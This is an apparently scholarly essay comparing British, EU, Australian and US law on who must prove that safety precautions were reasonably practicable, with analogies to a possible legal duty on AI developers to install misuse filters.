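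The director's lawyer, John Cooper, added that his client could go to prison, which had not been possible when the court decided *Davies*. A jury could convict someone without being sure of their guilt, and that person could then be jailed for two years.

The Court of Appeal refused permission. Lord Justice Bean's "short and simple answer" was that the House of Lords had expressly approved *Davies* in *Chargot*, and that this approval was binding. He acknowledged that the approval might have been obiter (not strictly necessary to the decision), in the limited sense that the question before the Lords had not been exactly the same. He also noted that the two-year maximum prison sentence already existed when the Lords decided *Chargot*, and had not deterred them from approving *Davies*.

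The court also said that section 40 was not disproportionate, but it did not answer Hodivala's criticisms one by one. Green and Moody (2021), in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions*, observe that the judges dealt with the central issue in three paragraphs because they felt bound. The case is therefore strong authority for upholding section 40, but it gives little guidance on whether the practical arguments against it are right. *Davies* and *Chargot* would support a new AI offence with the same wording, but under *Sheldrake* a judge would still have to decide whether the reasons for section 40 also applied to that offence.

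### Dangers that nobody could foresee

An accused that must prove it could not reasonably have done more will often want to argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident. The Court of Appeal considered that argument in *R v HTM* in 2006. HTM supplied traffic management for roadworks, and two of its employees died when equipment they were moving touched high-voltage overhead cables. CMS's *R v HTM reasonable practicability examined* records that the company argued it could not have foreseen that the men would disregard both their training and the warning signs on the equipment.

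HSE replied that foreseeability was irrelevant. The court sided with the company, according to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act*. A jury cannot apply the test in *Edwards* without knowing how likely the danger was. The less likely an accident seemed beforehand, the less expected harm a precaution would prevent, and the easier it is to justify omitting the precaution.

It was less clear whether foreseeability also affected what the prosecutor had to prove. In *EGS* the Court of Appeal held that the prosecutor need not prove that a risk was foreseeable, only that it was more than trivial or fanciful. But two years later, in *Baker*, the majority of the Supreme Court decided that whether a workplace is "safe" depends on the knowledge and standards of the time. The two dissenting judges would have judged safety with hindsight and considered foreseeability only when deciding what was reasonably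 practicable.

*Baker* was a civil case under an older Act, but the Court of Appeal soon applied its reasoning to sections 2 and 3 in two appeals heard together. In the first, an employee of Tangerine Confectionery died in a sweet-making machine that he was trying to unblock. The company said it could not have foreseen that he would enter the machine without isolating it. In the second, an agency worker was picking litter for Veolia beside a dual carriageway when a lorry hit the company's van, which then struck and killed him. Veolia blamed the accident on bad driving.

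Both companies lost. Lord Justice Hughes accepted that foreseeability is part of the jury's enquiry into both whether a material risk existed and what was reasonably practicable. But McManus and Balysz (2011) explain in *Sweet tangerine* that only the risk must be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. An employer can foresee that a machine might trap someone, or that traffic might hit a person working at the roadside, without foreseeing how it will happen. McManus and Balysz call the ruling a technical softening in favour of defendants and doubt that it will change the result in most cases.

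Employers also have to look for dangers. In *Controlled risks*, Veal, a solicitor who acted in the two appeals, quotes Hughes's view that the sections oblige employers "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". Veal concludes that employers need do nothing about wholly unforeseeable risks, but suspects that few such risks exist. If courts read an AI duty in the same way, a developer could not escape liability by showing that nobody had predicted a particular attacker's method. It would matter more whether the developer should have foreseen that kind of misuse.

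A company that knows more than its competitors may also have to act sooner. In *Baker*, the UK Supreme Court held that an average employer could rely until the late 1980s on a 1972 official code of practice that recommended a noise limit of 90 decibels. According to the court's own summary, *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011), average employers were potentially liable from the start of 1990, after allowing time to introduce protection. Two companies that had understood the danger of noise below that limit by early 1983 were potentially liable five years earlier, from the start of 1985. By analogy, a developer whose internal tests had revealed a danger could not use the rest of the industry's ignorance of it as a defence.

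### What evidence persuades a jury?

The law does not restrict how the accused proves its case, and in *Davies* the judges called the defence "flexible" for that reason. In *HTM* the Court of Appeal allowed an employer to rely on its training, instructions and safe systems of work. The defence can succeed even if an employee was careless, provided the employer had itself done everything reasonably practicable. CMS expected the ruling to change few outcomes, because HSE can usually show that management failings came before the employee's mistake.

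Records of regular inspections would help an employer to show that it had taken precautions, but records of a recurring fault that it had failed to fix would make it harder to claim that nothing more was practicable. In the Gatwick case, the airport had handed over reports of four earlier door faults, some involving the magnetic catches that held fire doors open. Both sides agreed that the reports were relevant to reasonable practicability, although they disagreed about which doors some of them described.

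Employers win some of these cases, but it is hard to tell how often they win because of section 40. In *R v Prest and Prest*, a gardener was spraying herbicide on an estate in Monmouthshire when a quad bike carrying the spray tank crushed him. Hubbard, in *Health & Safety Duties in Focus*, reports that the Crown charged the couple who had engaged him with offences under sections 3 and 4, and that the jury acquitted them. Temple Garden Chambers' *Keith Morton KC secures the acquittal of couple* (2025), written from the defence's side, says the couple argued that the work was domestic and so fell outside the business to which the duty applied, and that they had in any case done everything reasonably practicable. The verdict was unanimous, but juries do not give reasons, so either argument could have succeeded.

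A jury can also convict one defendant and acquit another in the same trial. In October 2016 a man fell to his death while surveying a structure at a car manufacturer's site. Crown Office Chambers' *Jury acquittal in long running fatal accident prosecution* (2023) reports that after a three-week trial the jury unanimously acquitted his employer, an engineering inspection company, and convicted the manufacturer under sections 2 and 3. These two acquittals show that a death does not make a conviction automatic, but they are weak evidence of how heavy the burden is in practice, because both accounts come from the successful barristers' chambers and neither includes the jury's reasons.

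### Penalties

The maximum penalty for breaching section 3 is two years' imprisonment, an unlimited fine, or both. A company can only be fined, but section 37 also makes a director or manager guilty if the prosecutor proves that the company committed the offence with that person's consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. Because the company's guilt may rest on section 40, a director could go to prison even though the jury was not sure that the company could reasonably have done more.

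Most penalties are far milder. The courts fined Tangerine £300,000, Veolia £225,000, and C-T Aviation £70,000 plus £30,000 in costs. Green and Moody, using HSE's statistics, report that the average fine per conviction rose from £27,000 in 2014/15 to £110,000 in 2019/20. In 2019/20, seven prosecutions led to fines of £1 million or more, and about 8% of convictions led to immediate custody. Fines of this size would be trivial for the largest AI companies, whose directors would probably have more to fear from section 37.

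## Why did the European Commission challenge the British test, and why did it lose?

The European Commission argued that the 1974 Act was too easy on employers, at a time when British defendants were arguing that section 40 was too hard on them. The Commission, which enforces European law against member states, objected to the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" in section 2. It first complained to the British government in September 1997, took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice in March 2005, and lost on 14 June 2007. The Court dismissed the case because the Commission had not proved it, without deciding whether an employer may leave out a precaution because of its cost.

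### What the directive requires

The complaint relied on *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), usually called the Framework Directive, which is still in force. Article 5(1) requires an employer to "ensure" that its workers are safe and healthy in everything connected with their work. It does not refer to what is practicable or reasonable.

Article 5(4) allows but does not require member states to exclude or limit an employer's responsibility in two situations. The first is when the cause was unusual, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control. The second is when an exceptional event had consequences the employer could not have avoided even with all due care. Lawyers call this kind of excuse force majeure.

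Article 6 adds principles of prevention, such as avoiding risks, tackling remaining risks at source, and protecting the whole workforce before relying on individual protection. None of these principles mentions cost. The preamble says that safety at work "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations", though the word "purely" could be read as allowing cost some weight.

### The Commission's argument

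According to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the Commission accepted that employers did not have to make work absolutely safe. But it argued that they were still responsible for the consequences of anything at work that harmed a worker, and that governments could excuse them only under Article 5(4). British law went further and excused any employer who proved that the necessary precaution would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Commission said that this test took account of cost, contrary to the preamble.

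The Commission also relied on the directive's history. Some earlier safety directives had included the words "reasonably practicable", and later ones had dropped them. During the negotiations Britain and Ireland had asked for the words to be included in the new directive, and the other governments had refused. Laurent Vogel, a researcher at a European trade union institute, wrote in ETUI-REHS's *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive* (March 2007) that the Belgian delegation had called it unacceptable to take costs and benefits into account.

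### How Britain defended the clause

The British government replied that the directive made employers responsible for protecting workers, but left each country to decide how to hold them liable when protection failed. It denied that Article 5(1) guaranteed a result. In its view, employers had a general duty to provide a safe workplace, and the more detailed articles and the principle of proportionality determined what that duty required.

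The government then cited gross disproportion and the reverse burden to show how strict British law was. Employers faced what it called "automatic" criminal liability, and could avoid it only by proving gross disproportion, regardless of their finances. The government added that criminal penalties deter employers better than damages do, because employers can insure against damages.

Britain also argued that its courts apply safety statutes to the letter, so without the qualification they would have to hold employers to an impossible standard. Agence Europe's *Commission's arguments against United Kingdom on health and safety at work* (2007) quotes a government spokesman's example of a worker who ignores a warning sign, breaks down a locked door, climbs onto a flat roof and falls off. The employer has plainly failed to "ensure" that worker's safety. Courts in some other member states can apply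 an absolute duty more flexibly. If that is right, the same unqualified duty in an AI law could be much stricter in Britain than in France.

The government cited Britain's accident record as evidence that the system worked. HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) gives a rate of 1.1 workplace deaths per 100,000 workers in 2003, against an average of 2.5 in the 15 countries compared. This is weak evidence for the clause itself, since many other things affect accident rates. Vogel objected that such figures leave out most work-related disease. He also cited an HSE report that estimated 1,300 accidents per 100,000 workers causing at least three days' incapacity, while employers had reported only 412.

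As a fallback, Britain argued that its clause had exactly the same scope as Article 5(4). This was difficult to defend because Article 5(4)'s exception for exceptional events covers harm that the employer could not have avoided with all due care, while the British test can also excuse harm that the employer could have avoided at a grossly disproportionate cost. The judges dismissed the case without needing to rule on this argument.

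### Liability without fault

The Court divided the complaint into two parts. It first asked whether the directive made employers liable for every workplace accident, even when they had done nothing wrong. If so, the British defence would have been unlawful.

The judges started with the wording of Article 5(1), which requires a safe working environment. Articles 6 to 12 and more specialised directives specify what that means, but Article 5(1) does not prescribe any form of liability.

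The court was not persuaded that governments wanted liability without fault just because they had refused to include a "reasonably practicable" clause in the directive. According to the minutes of the Council meeting at which ministers adopted the directive, the clause had been suggested to solve the difficulty that an absolute duty would cause in countries whose courts interpret written law literally.

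The Commission had also argued that because Article 5(4) lets governments excuse employers only in a few listed situations, employers must be liable in all others. The Court disagreed, holding that Article 5(4) clarifies how much room governments have when they write the directive into national law and does not oblige them to create no-fault liability. Finally, the Commission had not shown why no-fault liability was the only way to achieve the directive's aim of encouraging better safety.

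### How much safety must an employer provide?

The second part of the complaint was potentially more damaging to the British test. Even if a country may excuse employers that are not at fault, its law might still require too little of them. A law that let employers ignore serious dangers would breach the directive, whatever its rules on liability after an accident.

The Commission said that the employer's duty was absolute. But it conceded that the duty did not require zero risk, and that an employer might properly conclude from a risk assessment that some risks were too small to need any precaution. It stressed above all that the employer would remain responsible if an accident happened. This was again an argument about liability, on which the Commission had already lost.

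The European Court of Justice reasoned that nobody could tell how much the words "reasonably practicable" limited the duty without knowing what the duty required. The Commission had not explained those requirements clearly enough, so it had not shown that the British clause, as national courts had applied it, fell short of Article 5.

The Commission lost partly because it had the burden of proof. In this kind of action, it must prove the breach and give the Court the information it needs to find one, and it cannot rely on any presumption. Britain did not have to prove that its law complied, although that law requires employers to prove their defence.

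### The Advocate General's view of cost

Before the judges decided, Advocate General Paolo Mengozzi, a member of the Court, gave his Opinion, which is independent advice that the judges do not have to follow. He recommended dismissing the case because he, too, found no requirement of no-fault liability. But he thought the British test was incompatible with Article 5(1).

Brent McDonald, a barrister, quotes the relevant passages in *Being reasonable* (2007). Mengozzi's criterion was whether it is "technically feasible" to eliminate or reduce a risk. British law also weighs the cost of prevention against the harm, even for risks that the employer could eliminate. Britain had told the Court that this comparison would rarely favour the employer. Mengozzi replied that the comparison was still not permissible, because European law appeared to put the protection of the individual worker ahead of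 the business.

Mengozzi could still recommend dismissal because he thought the Commission had attacked only the clause's effect on liability, not its effect on the duty to prevent harm. Vogel thought this reading was wrong, and noted that the judge who prepared the report for the hearing had concluded the opposite. The Court did consider the duty, but found the Commission's explanation inadequate. It neither adopted nor rejected Mengozzi's view of cost.

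The three positions lead to different results for the misuse filter. If it costs £20 million and would avert £2 million of expected harm, the British test lets the developer leave it out. Mengozzi's test would require the developer to install it if that was technically feasible. Under the Commission's approach, the developer would be responsible if an attack succeeded, but it is unclear whether leaving out the filter would break the law before any attack happened. The Court identified this gap in the Commission's case.

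Mengozzi's test is stricter, but its limits are less clear. A developer can always eliminate a model's risk by not releasing it, which is technically easy. Mengozzi did not think that employers had to provide a "totally risk-free" workplace, so a legislature that copied his test would need another way to decide which risks a developer may take.

CMS's *Health & Safety*, written before the judgment, warned that if Britain lost, gross disproportion might no longer be relevant to an offence, and regulators might have to reconsider the use of ALARP in safety cases.

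### What the ruling left open

The Court concluded only that the Commission "has not established" that Britain had failed to fulfil its obligations. Supporters and opponents of the British test both read more into the judgment than that. HSE announced that the Court had "upheld" a key element of British law. The European Trade Union Confederation said the Court had accepted financial limits on the duty to ensure safety, according to ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers' health and safety* (2007). A digest in the New Law Journal's *Health and Safety* (2007) reported that Britain "has not failed to fulfil its obligations".

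The ruling is therefore authority that Article 5 does not require no-fault liability. It leaves open whether gross disproportion is the right test and whether a safety duty may depend on cost. The judges did not consider whether a reverse burden is fair to the accused. Because the case concerned workers, it did not test the duty to the public in section 3. It also does not settle what the EU's rules on AI models require, since those rules have their own wording.

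McDonald expected that the Court would normally accept the Advocate General's reasoning if the Commission brought another case based on it. He advised that lawyers could meanwhile cite the Opinion in British courts against any employer that relied on cost. Britain has since left the EU, so both possibilities matter much less for British law.

Angus Stewart, a Scottish lawyer who had won a case for an injured worker by relying on the directive, criticised the judgment's "Delphic obscurity" in *The Oracle has spoken* (2007). He thought it left the meaning of many detailed British safety regulations unsettled. He suggested that where a European directive imposed an unqualified duty, courts might still have to read "reasonably practicable" in the British version as a force majeure exception.

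Stewart also criticised the Commission's tactics. The Commission had been unable to contest what the British government told the Court about British law, and section 2 was a poor choice to challenge because employers hardly ever succeed with the defence when prosecuted. He thought the Commission might have done better to wait for an actual dispute between British litigants, whose lawyers could have argued about how the clause worked before the European Court ruled on the directive.

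Vogel had described a case in which a British local authority and a zoo owner disagreed about the clause. In 1994 a tiger killed a keeper at Howletts, a wild animal park in Kent, in the park's third fatal accident in ten years. The authority banned keepers from direct contact with adult tigers. A tribunal cancelled the ban, ruling that it was not reasonably practicable, and in 1996 the High Court agreed that the authority could not prohibit a dangerous practice that was essential to the nature of the business. The clause therefore limited the precautions that a regulator could demand, in a case that did not concern compensation or guilt. An AI developer might similarly argue that a dangerous capability was essential to its product.

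Vogel also cites a 1992 study of styrene, a hazardous chemical, in six countries. It found that British inspectors could not call for precautions costing more than 10 to 20% of what Italian or Scandinavian companies spent. But the study attributed this partly to the inspectors' lack of specialist training and the lack of a national assessment of the danger, so the clause was not the only cause.

British trade unions disagreed about whether the clause did much harm. UNISON, a large public-service union, wanted it abolished because employers used it as an excuse for doing little. An official at Prospect, the inspectors' union, told Vogel that the clause had never limited its members' ability to act against an employer, and that the real obstacle was a shortage of inspectors.

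### Too weak as well as too strict

A legislature that writes "reasonably practicable" into an AI bill should expect objections from both sides. Developers may say that the gross disproportion test makes them spend too much on small risks, as the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce argued for nuclear power in 2025. Safety campaigners may say, as the Commission did, that the phrase lets a company weigh preventable harm against the cost of preventing it. Requiring developers to prove gross disproportion does not fully answer the campaigners, because a developer that proves it may still leave the danger in place.

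Ireland at first joined Britain in resisting the change, but in 2005 it kept the phrase "reasonably practicable" and redefined it to match the directive's force majeure exception. Stewart reports that the Commission apparently approved. An AI bill could likewise define the phrase by technical feasibility, gross disproportion or another test. It would also need a separate rule on whether a developer that has taken every required precaution must still pay when its model causes harm.

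## Why did Australia put the burden back on the prosecution?

When Australia's governments agreed in 2008 to adopt one model safety law, only New South Wales and Queensland made employers prove that they could not reasonably have done more, while the other jurisdictions made the prosecutor prove that they could have. A panel of advisers recommended leaving the burden on the prosecutor, as most of the country already did. Its main reasons were that prosecutors are presumed to bear the burden of proving crimes, that it was proposing heavier penalties, and that inspectors had wide powers. The model law still refers to gross disproportion, so most of Australia now has a standard close to Britain's but doesn't require employers to prove that they met it.

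### The rules in New South Wales, Queensland and Victoria

Section 15 of New South Wales's Occupational Health and Safety Act 1983 required every employer to "ensure" the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work, without limiting this duty to what was practicable. An employer could escape conviction only by proving, under section 53, that compliance was not reasonably practicable or that the offence was due to causes beyond its control which it could not practicably have provided against.

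Queensland had different defences. The panel's first report, *National Review into Model Occupational Health and Safety Laws* (Stewart-Crompton, Mayman and Sherriff, 2008), explains that an accused employer there could prove that it had followed a regulation, ministerial notice or code of practice dealing with the risk. Otherwise, it had to prove that it had managed the risk in another way, with reasonable precautions and proper diligence.

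Victoria's law limited the duty itself to what was practicable, so in *Chugg v Pacific Dunlop* (1990) the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, held that the prosecutor had to prove practicability. Section 2 of Britain's 1974 Act also limits the duty this way, but section 40, which had no equivalent in Victoria's law, makes the accused prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

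### Kirk and the unnamed precaution

Graeme Kirk was a director of a company that owned a farm near Picton, New South Wales. He had no farming experience and was in poor health, so he relied on an experienced manager, Graham Palmer, to run the farm. In March 2001 Palmer was delivering steel to fencing contractors on an all-terrain vehicle when, for unknown reasons, he left the road and drove down a steep hillside with no track. The vehicle overturned and killed him.

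The state regulator prosecuted the company for failing to protect Palmer and the contractors. It also prosecuted Kirk, because the Act treated directors as guilty of their company's offence unless they proved they could not influence its conduct or had used all due diligence. The state's Industrial Court convicted both. Mondaq's *OHS prosecutions an allegation of failure to ensure safety is not enough* gives the fine as $121,000.

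The Industrial Court had long interpreted "ensure" as "guarantee, secure or make certain". It required a causal link between the risk and some failure by the employer, but did not require the prosecutor to say what the employer should have done. Most of the allegations against Kirk's company repeated the wording of the Act and added a reference to the vehicle. In one, the prosecutor alleged that the company had failed to maintain safe systems of work for the vehicle, without saying what was wrong with the systems it had.

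The High Court of Australia quashed the convictions in *Kirk v Industrial Relations Commission of New South Wales* (2010). It held that an employer commits the offence by failing to take a particular measure against an identifiable risk, so the charge must identify that measure. Otherwise the employer cannot use the defence, because it does not know which measure it must prove was not reasonably practicable. The Industrial Court had in effect required Kirk's company to show that it could not have eliminated any of the possible risks of using the vehicle.

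*Kirk* kept the reverse burden but made it narrower than the British one, since the House of Lords had held in *Chargot* that a prosecutor need not prove specific failures. Under *Kirk*, a prosecutor who thought an AI developer should have installed the misuse filter would have to name the filter in the charge. The developer would then have to prove only that the filter was not reasonably practicable, and could ignore safeguards the charge did not mention.

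The judgment came more than a year after the panel recommended ending the reverse burden, so it was not the reason for the recommendation.

### What the national review recommended

The panel received 243 submissions. Almost all the employers and industry bodies that took a position on the burden of proof strongly opposed placing it on the defendant, and unions strongly supported doing so. The governments of Victoria, South Australia and Western Australia wanted the prosecutor to prove everything, as in their own states. Queensland defended its existing law. The other five governments, including New South Wales, expressed no view.

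Supporters of the reverse burden relied on an argument that the Industry Commission, a federal advisory body, had made in 1995. The Commission said the duty holder could be expected to know the most about the costs and benefits of the available precautions, so it was more efficient for the duty holder to prove what was reasonably practicable. The English Court of Appeal later gave a similar reason for upholding section 40 in *Davies*.

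Stewart-Crompton and colleagues thought this argument gave too little weight to the regulator's powers to investigate. They quoted the judges in *Chugg*, who accepted that an employer may know its own workplace best but thought an inspector may know more about hazards across an industry and how to control them. The panel also suggested that if the accused had to prove its case, fairness might require reducing inspectors' powers. Hodivala later made a similar argument in the British care-home case.

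Penalties were another reason. The panel noted that laws which reverse the burden do not usually carry heavy fines or imprisonment, and it was recommending up to five years in prison for the most serious breaches. An earlier inquiry in New South Wales, led by Paul Stein, had wanted to keep the reverse burden and remove the Act's only prison sentence. Britain has both the reverse burden and prison sentences.

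The panel expected the change to make little practical difference in many cases. The judges in *Chugg* had pointed out that once a prosecutor has shown what caused a risk, how the employer could have removed it may be a matter of common sense. A court can then infer that the employer failed to do what was practicable, and the inference is stronger if the employer offers no evidence about cost or suitability. An employer may therefore have to answer the case even though it has no legal burden of proof, but it wins if the court is still in doubt.

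In Recommendation 62, the panel said the prosecutor should have to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. It also recommended putting "reasonably practicable" in the duty itself. Unions NSW and the Australian Council of Trade Unions wanted the phrase only in a defence, and some submissions said that putting it in the duty would weaken the duty to ensure safety. The panel replied that the phrase limits the duty wherever it appears, and that employers might not try to comply with a duty that looked impossible. It also said the European Court of Justice had approved the British standard, which overstated the ruling.

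Michael Tooma, a commercial lawyer, predicted that business would welcome the change, according to Fully Loaded's *The burden of proof will be shifted on to prosecutors*. Unions continued to raise the issue, and the ACTU's submission to a later review of the model laws included a section on a "partial reverse onus of proof".

### Section 18 puts cost last

The model law has no force until a state, territory or the federal parliament enacts it. New South Wales and Queensland both did so, with effect from 2012, while Victoria kept its own Act. The current text is in Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Bill* (2025), published by the national policy body for workplace safety. Section 17 requires a duty holder to eliminate risks so far as is reasonably practicable and, where it cannot, to minimise them so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 18 defines the phrase as what could reasonably be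 done at the time, after weighing all relevant matters, including:

1. how likely the hazard or risk is
2. how much harm might result
3. what the duty holder knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and ways to eliminate or minimise it
4. whether suitable ways to do so are available
5. what they would cost, "including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk".

The duty holder may consider cost only after it has assessed the risk and the available precautions. Victoria's 2004 Act, on which the panel based its definition, listed the same five matters but did not say that cost came last or mention gross disproportion. Under section 18, an AI developer would have to work out how likely an attack was, how much damage it could do and what would prevent it before citing the misuse filter's £20 million cost.

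The *Explanatory Memorandum* (2010) to the model law describes the last step as deciding whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, as in the British test. The section itself is a little less clear, because one could argue from the word "including" that a smaller disproportion should also be given some weight. The section also doesn't specify how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, so the choice of disproportion factor is as open as it is in Britain.

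The main duty, in section 19 of the model law, requires a business to protect workers and anyone else its work might put at risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Failing to do what was reasonably practicable is therefore part of the offence, and the prosecutor must prove that failure because the model law has no equivalent of section 40.

### What must a prosecutor prove?

The High Court explained the prosecutor's task in a case about a death at a chicken farm. Baiada Poultry, a Victorian processor, had hired one contractor to catch chickens and load them with a forklift, and another to truck them to its plant. One night in December 2005, a chicken catcher with no forklift licence was moving stacks of crates on the truck. A stack fell on the truck driver, Mario Azzopardi, and killed him.

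The prosecution alleged that Baiada had failed to take several precautions, such as separating pedestrians from the forklift, telling drivers to stay in their vehicles, and ensuring that a trained person operated the forklift. Baiada called no witnesses, but argued that it had no control over the forklift and that it could rely on experienced contractors to do work it could not do itself. The jury found it guilty and the court fined it $100,000, according to the High Court of Australia's *Appellant's Chronology*.

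But the judge had not told the jurors that the prosecutor had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that hiring these contractors was not enough. Victoria's Court of Appeal agreed that this was a mistake. A majority still upheld the conviction, because the danger was obvious and safety instructions would have cost very little.

In *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012), the High Court of Australia set the conviction aside and ordered a new trial. Baiada's legal right to give its contractors safety instructions showed only that it could have given them. The prosecutor also had to prove that giving them was a reasonably practicable way to make the work safe. The jury would have had to consider whether Baiada should have given instructions, checked that the contractors followed them, enforced them, or done something else. The Court of Appeal's majority had not considered how Baiada would check,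 what checking would cost, or how likely the accident was. A jury could have convicted Baiada on the evidence, but was not bound to.

The judges treated reasonable practicability as an element of the offence. The model law puts the phrase in the same place, so the same reasoning should apply. To convict the developer in the filter example, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that installing the filter was reasonably practicable, given its cost and the likelihood of an attack. Proving that the filter existed and might have helped would not be enough. A developer that had relied on an outside firm to test its model could argue, as Baiada did, that this was sufficient, and the prosecutor would have to prove that it was not.

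Prosecutors can still win convictions when they bear the burden of proof. Mondaq's *Court emphasises general safety practices insufficient for WHS Act compliance* reports that a New South Wales judge convicted the company JBS after finding beyond reasonable doubt that it had failed to take some reasonably practicable steps to protect a worker.

### Did moving the burden affect safety?

There is no good evidence on whether the reverse burden improved employers' compliance or safety records. Stewart-Crompton and colleagues looked for such improvements in New South Wales and Queensland in 2008, but could not establish whether the reverse burden had made a material difference. Deaths and serious injuries had fallen significantly in both states, but they noted that other states could be argued to have improved more. They considered the national statistics too unreliable to show the effect of a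 particular legal provision.

Comparing the years before and after 2012 would not isolate the effect of moving the burden of proof, because the model law also changed much else. It extended the main duty from employers to anyone conducting a business, and gave company officers their own duty to exercise due diligence. The panel had also recommended higher penalties and stronger powers for inspectors. In New South Wales, *Kirk* had required prosecutors to draft more specific charges since 2010.

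A better test would compare New South Wales and Queensland with places such as South Australia, which also adopted the model law but had never reversed the burden. That comparison would still be imperfect because the states started with different penalties. In 2008 the maximum fine for a company's ordinary breach was $550,000 in New South Wales, $225,000 in Queensland and $600,000 in South Australia.

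Conviction rates could mislead too. If prosecutors respond to a heavier burden by dropping their weaker cases, they may bring fewer prosecutions but win as large a share of trials as before. A researcher would need to know which cases prosecutors decided not to bring.

Individual acquittals are also hard to interpret. Hearsay (2025), a Queensland legal journal, reports on a conviction over a worker's electrocution, brought under a separate electrical safety law. The state's Court of Appeal overturned it because the prosecutor had not proved when an overhead power line had sagged far enough to create the danger. A British prosecutor must also prove that there was a risk before section 40 requires anything of the accused, so the acquittal may not be a consequence of making prosecutors prove more.

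## Why does US law usually make the regulator prove the danger?

In the United States, arguments about proof often come before any prosecution, when an industry challenges a federal agency's safety rule in court. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, normally requires whoever proposes a rule to justify it, and for safety rules that is the agency. Congress can reverse this burden, as it has for new drugs and pesticides. Where it has not, two Supreme Court decisions on workplace safety show what an agency must prove and how far it must consider cost.

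Both decisions concerned the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The Act gives employers a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. It also lets the Secretary of Labor set detailed standards through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Section 3(8) defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment. For toxic materials, section 6(b)(5) also requires the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure.

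### Benzene and the search for a significant risk

Benzene, an industrial chemical also present in petrol, causes leukaemia. OSHA limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm) from 1971 and cut the limit to 1 ppm in 1978. The strong evidence of leukaemia came from workers who had breathed much higher concentrations. Only one study pointed to a danger below 10 ppm. In that study, Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when it would have expected 0.2. The researchers did not regard this as proof, because all three had probably worked with other suspected carcinogens and no workers in the study with much heavier exposure had died of leukaemia.

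OSHA filled the gap with a general policy. It presumed that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set the limit at the lowest level industry could feasibly achieve. In effect, the industry had to prove that a safe level existed. Nobody could do that, since even the industry's own witnesses agreed that only zero exposure would protect every worker from any risk.

In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, five of the nine US Supreme Court justices voted against OSHA's new benzene limit, but they did not all agree on why. Justice Stevens wrote the leading opinion, called a plurality opinion because it lacked a majority. He held that before OSHA issues any permanent standard, it must find that the workplace poses a significant risk and that a change in practices can reduce it. He reasoned that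 a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, just as driving a car or breathing city air can.

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from cancer after a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be a significant risk. But he thought a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene. He left the agency to decide where to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million. He accepted that this was largely a policy choice, although the agency needs evidence for its estimate of the risk.

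Stevens's one-in-a-thousand figure resembles HSE's annual ceiling for workers, but he gave no period for it and used it only to illustrate a risk large enough for a regulator to act on.

Stevens then put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm was "at least more likely than not" to present a significant risk. Congress had moved the burden to industry in some laws on toxic substances but not in this Act, which suggested that it wanted the normal rule here. He also worried about how much power OSHA's policy would give it. The agency had tentatively classed 269 substances as proven carcinogens, and could have imposed enormous costs for little benefit.

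Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion about the burden. Justice Powell, who joined most of the rest, thought OSHA had at least tried to meet its burden. He found the question close but agreed that OSHA had failed.

Stevens said that OSHA could meet this burden without waiting for deaths, calculating an exact probability or reaching scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions that risked overprotecting workers, as long as reputable scientific opinion supported those assumptions. After justifying an exposure limit, it could also require monitoring and medical tests at lower exposures, and use the results to decide whether to tighten the limit. Powell added that OSHA could rely on expert opinion if no known method gave a reasonable estimate of the risk.

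Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the Act did not require proof of a significant risk. He also argued that direct evidence about levels between 1 and 10 ppm would not be available in the foreseeable future, because leukaemia can take from two to more than 20 years to appear and few employers had measured past exposure. In his view, making OSHA prove the size of the risk would therefore leave workers to bear the consequences of scientific uncertainty, although Congress had passed the Act to protect them.

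Stevens replied that inability was not the only reason OSHA hadn't estimated the benefits. An industry witness had estimated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected that estimate partly because it thought it had to choose the most protective feasible level, however few deaths that would prevent. OSHA itself estimated that compliance would cost about $266 million for equipment and at least $187 million in first-year operating costs.

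### Cotton dust and the meaning of "feasible"

The Benzene case left open whether OSHA must weigh costs against benefits once it has found a significant risk. The Court answered that question a year later in a case about cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis. At least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, about one in 12, had the most disabling form of the disease.

This time OSHA had data on how the danger changed with exposure. About 25% of workers would develop at least the mildest grade of the disease at 500 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air, and about 13% would at 200 micrograms. OSHA chose 200 for yarn manufacturing and set looser limits for weaving and other processes. The industry wanted 500 for yarn, and argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the costs and benefits of its rule.

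In *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to three. Justice Brennan consulted dictionaries and concluded that "feasible" meant "capable of being done", and that Congress had already balanced costs and benefits by putting workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable. OSHA therefore did not have to do a cost-benefit analysis, and could not use one to justify a weaker limit than the Act required.

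The majority also accepted that standards for toxic materials must address significant risks, so that part of the Benzene plurality's reasoning now had majority support. OSHA had little trouble meeting this requirement for cotton dust because it had good evidence of how many workers would fall ill at each level of dust.

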